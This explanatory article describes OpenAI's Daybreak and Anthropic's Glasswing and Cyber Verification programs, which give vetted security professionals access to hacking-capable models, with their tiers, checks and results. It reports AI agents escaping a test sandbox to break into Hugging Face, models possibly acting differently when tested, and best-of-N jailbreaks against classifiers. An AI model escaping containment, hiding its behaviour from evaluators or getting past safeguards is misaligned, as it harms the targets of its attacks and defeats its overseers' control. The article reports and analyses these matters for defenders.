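Unlike organization verification, OpenAI's program for security professionals relaxes a model's safeguards for people and companies that pass further checks. OpenAI launched the program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and has since made it part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Its two access tiers are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware, and Daybreak Red, for specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

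### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI was preparing the program by December 2025, after its models had improved at hacking. Their scores on capture-the-flag challenges, where contestants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned that coming models might reach "High" on its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous capabilities. A High model could help with complex intrusions or with zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The next level, "Critical", is for models that can develop working zero-day exploits without human help, as ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains.

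The program opened on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Machine Herald (2026), which publishes machine-written news, reported that the program had three levels of access from the start. On April 14, OpenAI said it was expanding the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and would add tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Anthropic had announced its parallel program, Project Glasswing, a week earlier.

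That day OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests and available only to users in the highest tier. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* lists its main uses as malware analysis, vulnerability research and working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organizations, mostly large banks and established security or technology companies. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits, with the first grants going to four smaller security firms: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK government institutes that test AI models to evaluate. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May.

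In July, OpenAI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI took days to notice. Checking users cannot address this risk, because the agents were OpenAI's own. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its next flagship model, Astra, in early August because of the hacking ability it had shown in safety tests, and expanded Daybreak a few days later.

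The August 10 expansion created Blue and Red and introduced GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red customers. OpenAI rated the new model High, below Critical. On September 1 it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and also rated Critical, to selected Red customers. ENTER.CO names Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Perplexity and Mozilla among them, and says OpenAI planned to give the remaining Red customers access within weeks.

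A model's rating affects who can get reduced refusals. An individual who passes an ID check can get them on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. To get them on Astra, the individual needs to belong to an organization that OpenAI has approved for Red.

### What Blue and Red unlock

Blue lifts the classifiers' blocks on defensive work but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI therefore trains separate cyber models that refuse fewer requests and offers them only through Red.

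OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of requests for advanced attacks, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue is thus almost useless for this kind of work, but the test doesn't cover the everyday defensive tasks Blue is meant for. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for those tasks in its announcement.

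In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user requests a macOS tool that gets past the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6 Cyber complied. A thief could use the tool as easily as a penetration tester, so the safety of the answer depends heavily on whether OpenAI has given the right person access.

The table shows what each tier unlocked after GPT-6 Cyber's release in November 2026, according to OpenAI's help page. "Standard" means the safeguards every user gets.

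| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, unless the user's organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Standard | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only customers who already had it; leaves the API on February 1, 2027 |
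| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a separate approval |

Blue does not fully cover OpenAI's newest models. It reduces refusals in GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later. OpenAI said in an earlier version of the page that it was working on reduced refusals for Blue customers using Astra. The later version allows them only for Blue users in organizations with Red approval, which excludes anyone working alone.

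Even after approval, classifiers can stop a request, slow it down or send it to a weaker model if it looks high-risk or ambiguous. Even Red customers can get refusals. OpenAI's setup guide for companies suggests testing access by asking for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It warns that the model may decline and offer to build a harmless checker instead.

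The rules also limit customers to testing systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and bar them from reselling access or building it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI makes an exception for approved security companies, which can use Blue or Red models in the services they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 such partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare. Their clients receive the findings but not access to the models. A small company with no security staff can therefore benefit from the models by paying a partner.

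### An individual's application

To get Daybreak Blue, a freelance penetration tester must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the program and have an eligible paid ChatGPT plan. She doesn't need Daybreak to scan her own code, since people can use OpenAI's separate scanning tool, Codex Security, without joining an enterprise program, according to *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, practitioner jakubfras's account of joining Daybreak.

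She first secures her account by turning on Advanced Account Security, a ChatGPT setting that disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery by email. She then registers at least two stronger ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy. A passkey saved on her phone or in a password manager doesn't count as the physical key, and OpenAI also rejects two models of key, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

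She stores her recovery keys and signs in again. If she later loses her sign-in methods, she can use a recovery key to start a recovery process with a 48-hour wait. If she loses the recovery keys too, she may permanently lose the account, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the setting.

She can start the identity check only after that. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona, which also handles Anthropic's ID checks, runs the check, which covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. She then chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak and waits for a decision. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval.

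OpenAI announced the hardware-key rule in July 2026. Individual members originally had to comply by September 1 or return to ordinary access, but OpenAI later moved the deadline for existing members to October 1. Members who turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval and must then repeat the identity check.

The rule addresses part of Avivah Litan's criticism of OpenAI's organization checks, that criminals will use a verified customer's stolen credentials. A thief can't get into the penetration tester's account by tricking her into revealing a password, because the account no longer has one. The key protects her much less if an intruder already controls the computer she is signed in on. OpenAI also can't judge her intentions from the key, since a criminal can buy the same one.

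Once approved, she uses the models through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where she can switch on reduced refusals, which are off by default. Individuals could also use Blue through the API until OpenAI ended that access on November 20, 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). Their API keys still work, but with the usual refusals. To keep reduced refusals in her own software, she has to move to a business account.

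A freelancer cannot apply for Red, even with excellent credentials and a contract to attack a client's network. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could have both tiers, but its later help page limits Red to businesses, apart from some individuals who have it as an exception. The IAPS scheme would similarly place her behind organizations that protect more people when granting access to a high-risk model.

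### A company's application

A company starts with an intake form. Any employee can begin it, but an administrator has to submit it. The form covers the organization, its relationship with OpenAI and how it plans to use the models. The administrator also has to show a government ID.

The legal terms attached to the form are stricter than an ordinary software contract. The company promises that its answers are true and that it will report any changes, and a false answer counts as a serious breach. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it chooses, without a refund. If someone misuses the company's credentials and a third party sues OpenAI, the company must cover the cost, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. These terms give the company a financial reason to supervise its staff, which checking an individual's passport doesn't. On the form, OpenAI acknowledges that the checks won't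 prevent all misuse.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. Persona emails the company's contact to verify the business (a "know your business" check). OpenAI then separately reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and may approve it for Blue, Red or both. The company gets a welcome email when the setup is ready, but nothing changes for its staff until an administrator turns Daybreak on.

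For API access, an owner of the company's account enables the approved tier for a named project, and requests must use a key from that project. The default project that comes with every account is not eligible, so a company cannot accidentally reduce refusals for all its software. For staff who sign in through ChatGPT, the administrator enables Daybreak for particular roles. Red customers must also use single sign-on, which lets the company control all employee logins in one place.

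The developer also sets the access level on each request, choosing standard safeguards, Blue or Red. With earlier models, a request that left the setting out got the highest tier available, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards it gets standard safeguards. The new default reduces accidents, such as an automated agent running an ordinary task with unnecessarily weak safeguards. The setting doesn't verify authorization, because whoever writes the request chooses it, and OpenAI has no direct way of knowing whether the target system's owner gave permission.

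GPT-6 Cyber has extra conditions. A company needs separate approval to use the model, and by default the API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key won't work from a thief's own computer. Projects covered by a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts and answers, generally have to set up Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI counts among its safeguards against misuse. Daybreak customers have to request Zero Data Retention separately.

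Customers can reach some Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, but they still need OpenAI's approval. A separate government version is for work that supports an approved government mission. Its terms forbid offensive operations, and contractors may use it only for that mission.

### Participants and results

OpenAI has been vague about how many people take part. In April it aimed for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and in November it still said only that "thousands" of security professionals were participating, according to *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, a TechCrunch article by Fernholz. OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of applications, approvals or rejections, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is.

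The models' results are much better documented, though nearly all of them were reported by OpenAI itself. In August, the company said GPT-5.6 Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, which together let an attacker escape one of its protections. Google fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI also reported at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel, its central component. OpenAI quoted Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps as saying that the model took less than a day to solve problems that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts.

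On OpenAI's benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Cyber was better than the general model it came from at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploit test with the standard limit on steps, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access came first. In August, Red customers mainly gained a model that refused less.

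GPT-6 Cyber is a clearer improvement. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 42.4% for Astra. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber also completed 95% of the tasks in a test against business software such as GitLab and found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test without access to source code.

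Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity, and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Business Today reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were new. The Linux search took about 30 hours and cost $1.2 million.

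Accounts differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, says owners had patched all of them. Help Net Security says Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and ENTER.CO describes the Linux patches as candidates awaiting the maintainers. The more cautious accounts are easier to believe, since maintainers would need time to review hundreds of kernel patches, and repairing flaws has not become easier as quickly as finding them.

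These figures show what the models can do when OpenAI uses them. They are weaker evidence that the access program protects anyone, because OpenAI could have searched Firefox and Linux without giving outsiders access. Max Justicz's case is more relevant. He runs technology at a robotics startup and looks for security flaws as a hobby. Using GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue, he found a flaw in two hours that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He reported it to the developers, who fixed it. Fernholz reports no known attacks using the flaw. Justicz spent about $5,000 finding several exploits.

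OpenAI has also tested whether the models stay within their permitted targets, an issue that the Hugging Face break-in made urgent. In a version of ExploitGym with an out-of-bounds service as bait, GPT-6 Cyber left the bait alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in 94.49% of tests without instructions. Even a low failure rate matters when customers run many agents. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cyber preparedness work, also admitted that models may notice they are being tested and behave differently, ENTER.CO reports.

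Smaller organizations may find it harder to pay for access than to pass the checks. OpenAI now offers $1 billion in Daybreak credits, a hundred times its April commitment. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises the credits to defenders, and ENTER.CO describes them as aimed at teams with few resources, including governments. If the credits reach those teams, they would partly answer the objection that restricted models favor organizations that already have money.

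### Complaints from security researchers

The oldest complaint about the program is that the models refuse legitimate requests. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had met persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6 Cyber, which solved the problem for Red customers but left Blue almost unchanged on advanced requests. In November Justicz said OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's own table partly supports him, because it shows that Blue gives no benefit to individuals using the newest models. It is unclear whether Blue also became weaker on the older models.

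Justicz also said that he only had to upload a photo of his driver's license to join. If a license is enough to get in, OpenAI has good reason to limit what Blue unlocks, but that limit also restricts professionals who could have proved much more about themselves. OpenAI has since strengthened account security, but individuals still don't have to show a professional qualification or an employer's letter. Other researchers complain that attackers can use open-weight models with the refusals removed while defenders wait for permission. OpenAI replied that it wants to "dramatically expand" Daybreak to organizations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers.

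Applicants outside the supported regions cannot get access, though OpenAI says it may add regions and that people elsewhere can still use ChatGPT. The company does not promise a decision by any date, saying the identity check may be quick but the timing depends on the wider review and setup. Rejected applicants can try again if the system offers another attempt. Support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it, so an honest researcher may never learn why they were rejected.

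OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and emailed their holders to ask them to verify again. It apologized and called the fault "our error", but it judged the new applications under its current rules and did not promise that anyone would regain access. It has not said what the fault was or how many accounts were involved. The most likely explanation is that the system had approved people without fully checking them, which would mean that some users had received reduced refusals without properly qualifying. Users who had joined in good faith lost access whatever the cause.

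The sharpest dispute came in October 2026, when OpenAI told individual Blue users that from November 29 it would train its models on their Daybreak sessions, even if they had opted out. Business accounts were unaffected. OpenAI said the change would also strengthen its safeguards against misuse. But security researchers' sessions can contain unfixed flaws or a client's private code. OpenAI had also required these same users to turn on Advanced Account Security, which switches training off.

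After an immediate backlash, OpenAI sent a second email promising a specific way to opt out, Infobae reports. By November 5 it was telling customers that they could keep opting out, according to The Vanguard USA. Some researchers had already said they would leave. Members of a trusted-access program also need to trust the provider, because the people with the most valuable findings have the most to lose if those findings leak.

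## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic gave its strongest security model to about 50 organizations in April 2026 and made most individual researchers wait until October, though open-source maintainers could apply earlier through a separate program. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted individuals early and added more demanding tiers as its models improved. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models within months and perhaps release them without safeguards, so it wanted the owners of the most widely used software to find and repair flaws in it first. This head start helps only to the extent that they repair the flaws, and Anthropic has reported far fewer repairs than flaws found.

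### From 50 organizations to 200

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The developers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

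Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to the model. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

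Anthropic held the model back because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. It expected them to interfere with some legitimate security work, so it promised a Cyber Verification Program through which professionals could apply for relief from the safeguards.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organizations whose code attackers could use to cause a catastrophe. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project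 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

A week later Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, with strict classifiers, and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, without some of those classifiers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* confirms that the two share the same underlying model. Using one model is cheaper and faster than training separate cyber models, as OpenAI does, but it gives up part of the protection that Wybitul saw in separate models. Fable 5 contains the restricted ability, so someone who got past its classifiers could in principle reach much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted organizations.

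### The single-level program and the August compromise

The Cyber Verification Program had opened by late May. It had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at hacking than Mythos. According to Cycode, a software security company that joined, membership lifted Anthropic's block on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but not its block on work with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

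An applicant at the company Fintable posted Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), dated September 2. Anthropic told the applicant it would no longer block basic penetration testing, simulated attacks or bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) by default. The approval covered one Anthropic organization (a customer account), so a company with several had to apply for each.

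This left out security teams that wanted Mythos but did not run software important enough for Glasswing. On August 21, Anthropic offered some of them the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behavior happens when a malicious user can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a patch or a security alert.

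Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could now run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a scanning tool. A user selects a code repository, the model searches it, and the tool returns each suspected flaw with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. The user cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

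A list of flaws in someone else's code still helps an attacker. Anthropic describes the tool as a scanner for "code you own", but it didn't explain in the announcement how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy open-source code into a repository. The restriction makes attacks harder, but it doesn't prevent the first step, which is finding the flaw.

### Three tiers from October 6

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification program and created three access tiers. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 after designating it on November 9. The tiers differ in how much the classifiers block. At OpenAI, a customer's tier also determines which models they can use.

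The table gives the rules for new applicants as of November 2026, mainly from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The detail about ransomware comes from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems |
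| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals on any paid plan | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans |
| Evidence | Identity check for a person or business check for an organization; description of the security work | Business check; proof of a real testing team or firm, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Business check; authorization to test critical systems; account of what Red Team Access prevents |
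| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
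| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |
| Still prohibited | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same activities; classifiers also stop ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems | The same activities, but with the fewest classifier blocks |

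Individuals applying for Defense Access go through Anthropic's usual ID check and describe their security work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

The required Red Team evidence depends on the type of applicant. A penetration testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalog, the public list of known software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own red team must show that the company has a security program and confirm that someone with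 authority over each system approves every test in advance.

Under these rules, a two-person testing firm can qualify but a freelancer working alone cannot, however good her record. OpenAI's Daybreak Red has the same restriction. Anthropic at least makes clear that she could qualify by registering a company, bringing in a certified colleague, and then waiting a year.

Anthropic asks organizations to attest to their security controls, which is weaker than an audit. But it enforces the rule on API keys itself through the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts. The Console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. From December 15, 2026, Defense members will also need phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer be able to use static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends switching to Workload Identity Federation, which gives software short-lived credentials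 in place of a stored secret.

Approval covers work on the member's own systems and independent bug bounty research. Members who want to use the program for clients must apply again, separately for each service or product, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, as long as data retention is on. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. Members who serve clients without approval can be removed from the program.

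Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. It gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%, about the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported.

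For this kind of attack, the classifiers don't restrain Red Team members, so Anthropic has to rely on having admitted the right organizations and on detecting misuse afterwards. The four successes under Defense Access are a smaller problem, but they matter because an individual can get that tier with an ID and a plausible description of her work. The benchmark can't measure how often Defense Access interferes with legitimate work, because its challenges are attacks that the tier is supposed to stop. Anthropic warns that members may still get refusals for allowed work.

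Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, without reapproval for the models they already used, but new applicants must show that they are authorized to attack systems such as interbank transfer networks. Anthropic tells most critical infrastructure operators that they don't need Specialized Access.

### Why Anthropic keeps members' data

Members of the Cyber Verification Program must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the answers they get from every model they use through it. Since June 9, Anthropic has kept data from Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days, even for customers outside the program and businesses whose contracts had promised zero data retention.

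Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards, and each one may look harmless or fail. An espionage campaign may be spread over several accounts. A classifier that examines each exchange and then discards it will miss both. Anthropic also reported misuse through stolen customer credentials, where abnormal behavior over time may be the only clue. Retaining exchanges matters even more for approved members, because Anthropic has removed the classifiers that would otherwise block their requests.

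By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Many of the defenders Anthropic most wanted could not accept this. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see confidential information, and storing it with another company means changing contracts and notifying their own customers. Anthropic announced an alternative on September 1, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks.

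Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the data in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Customers can choose each part separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

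The design suits cases where someone steals a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer itself is dishonest, because that customer would receive the warning about its own conduct. Initial vetting therefore matters more for anyone who uses the fully automated version.

Anthropic had promised broad availability later in the fall, but after November 9 its list of *Covered Models* still described the system as being introduced in phases. In the meantime, organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the Cyber Verification Program internally with zero data retention. For them, Anthropic has for now given up the monitoring it calls necessary. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock platform cannot join until the new system arrives unless they have an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety warnings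 that the program requires by default.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

Organizations that searched their own code had impressive early results. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) progress report of May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla compared different versions of the browser and may have put in more effort the second time, so its comparison can't isolate the model's contribution. OpenAI's researchers later found more flaws in Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber, so Mozilla's search had not found them all.

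Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%).

By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports of all severities across 281 projects, or about 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

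The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic argued that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It added that the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that volunteers already had too much to do. The disclosure-period explanation no longer applies to the May reports, whose 90 days ended in August.

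Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that it had found 5,500 more by October. It rated more than 33,000 of the total high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that organizations had released over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be somewhat higher than that ratio suggests.

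Anthropic also expected the true impact to be at least five times higher than these figures, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from 33 reports by some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways. The partners who answered may also have been the ones with the most to report.

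Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, is a persistent critic of the program. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, published on November 9, 2026, examines the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. On November 2, the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. It had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September 8.

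Garrity is too harsh in treating the ledger's 217 fixes as the result of Glasswing as a whole. The ledger began with the 23,019 findings from Anthropic's open-source scan, so it does not seem to cover the partners' repairs to their own products, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws. He also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although an entry doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the flaw. But he is right that open-source repairs have fallen far behind. The ledger also listed 1,670 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic updates it in large batches, which may explain part of the jump. The rest of the increase suggests that other people were finding the same flaws, so the head start was running out before the reported flaws were fixed.

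He found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figure is hard to interpret, because it would also be low if the program got to the flaws before attackers did.

When Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission on October 8, it acknowledged, "We haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The longer-term program will send engineers as well as models to defenders of power grids and water systems. Anthropic's human reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible open-source flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports directly to maintainers who sign up, without human review.

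The quality of these unreviewed reports seems to vary by project. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. According to Anthropic, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The encryption project wolfSSL received 74 reports, only two of them false, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also quotes Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl, as crediting the scanner with finding one of the most serious curl flaws in years. Yet Garrity counted 34 published reports on curl and found that the project had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and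 not yet assessed nine.

A volunteer has to read the 19 rejected reports as carefully as the rest, so with the scanner, maintainers do the checking instead of Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic sets no 90-day deadline for findings that nobody has validated. It intends the service only for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so projects with the fewest people benefit least.

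Access to Mythos was probably not the main obstacle to fixing flaws. In three weeks, Enterprise customers used Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. These customers had staff who could approve a fix the same day, while open-source projects depend on volunteers to check reports and to design and release patches.

### Who decides which defenders get an advantage

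In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the two companies as a new center of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Early access mattered because the launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products and had the model six months before competitors outside Glasswing could apply for it through the Cyber Verification Program. The AI companies also earn money from the models they restrict.

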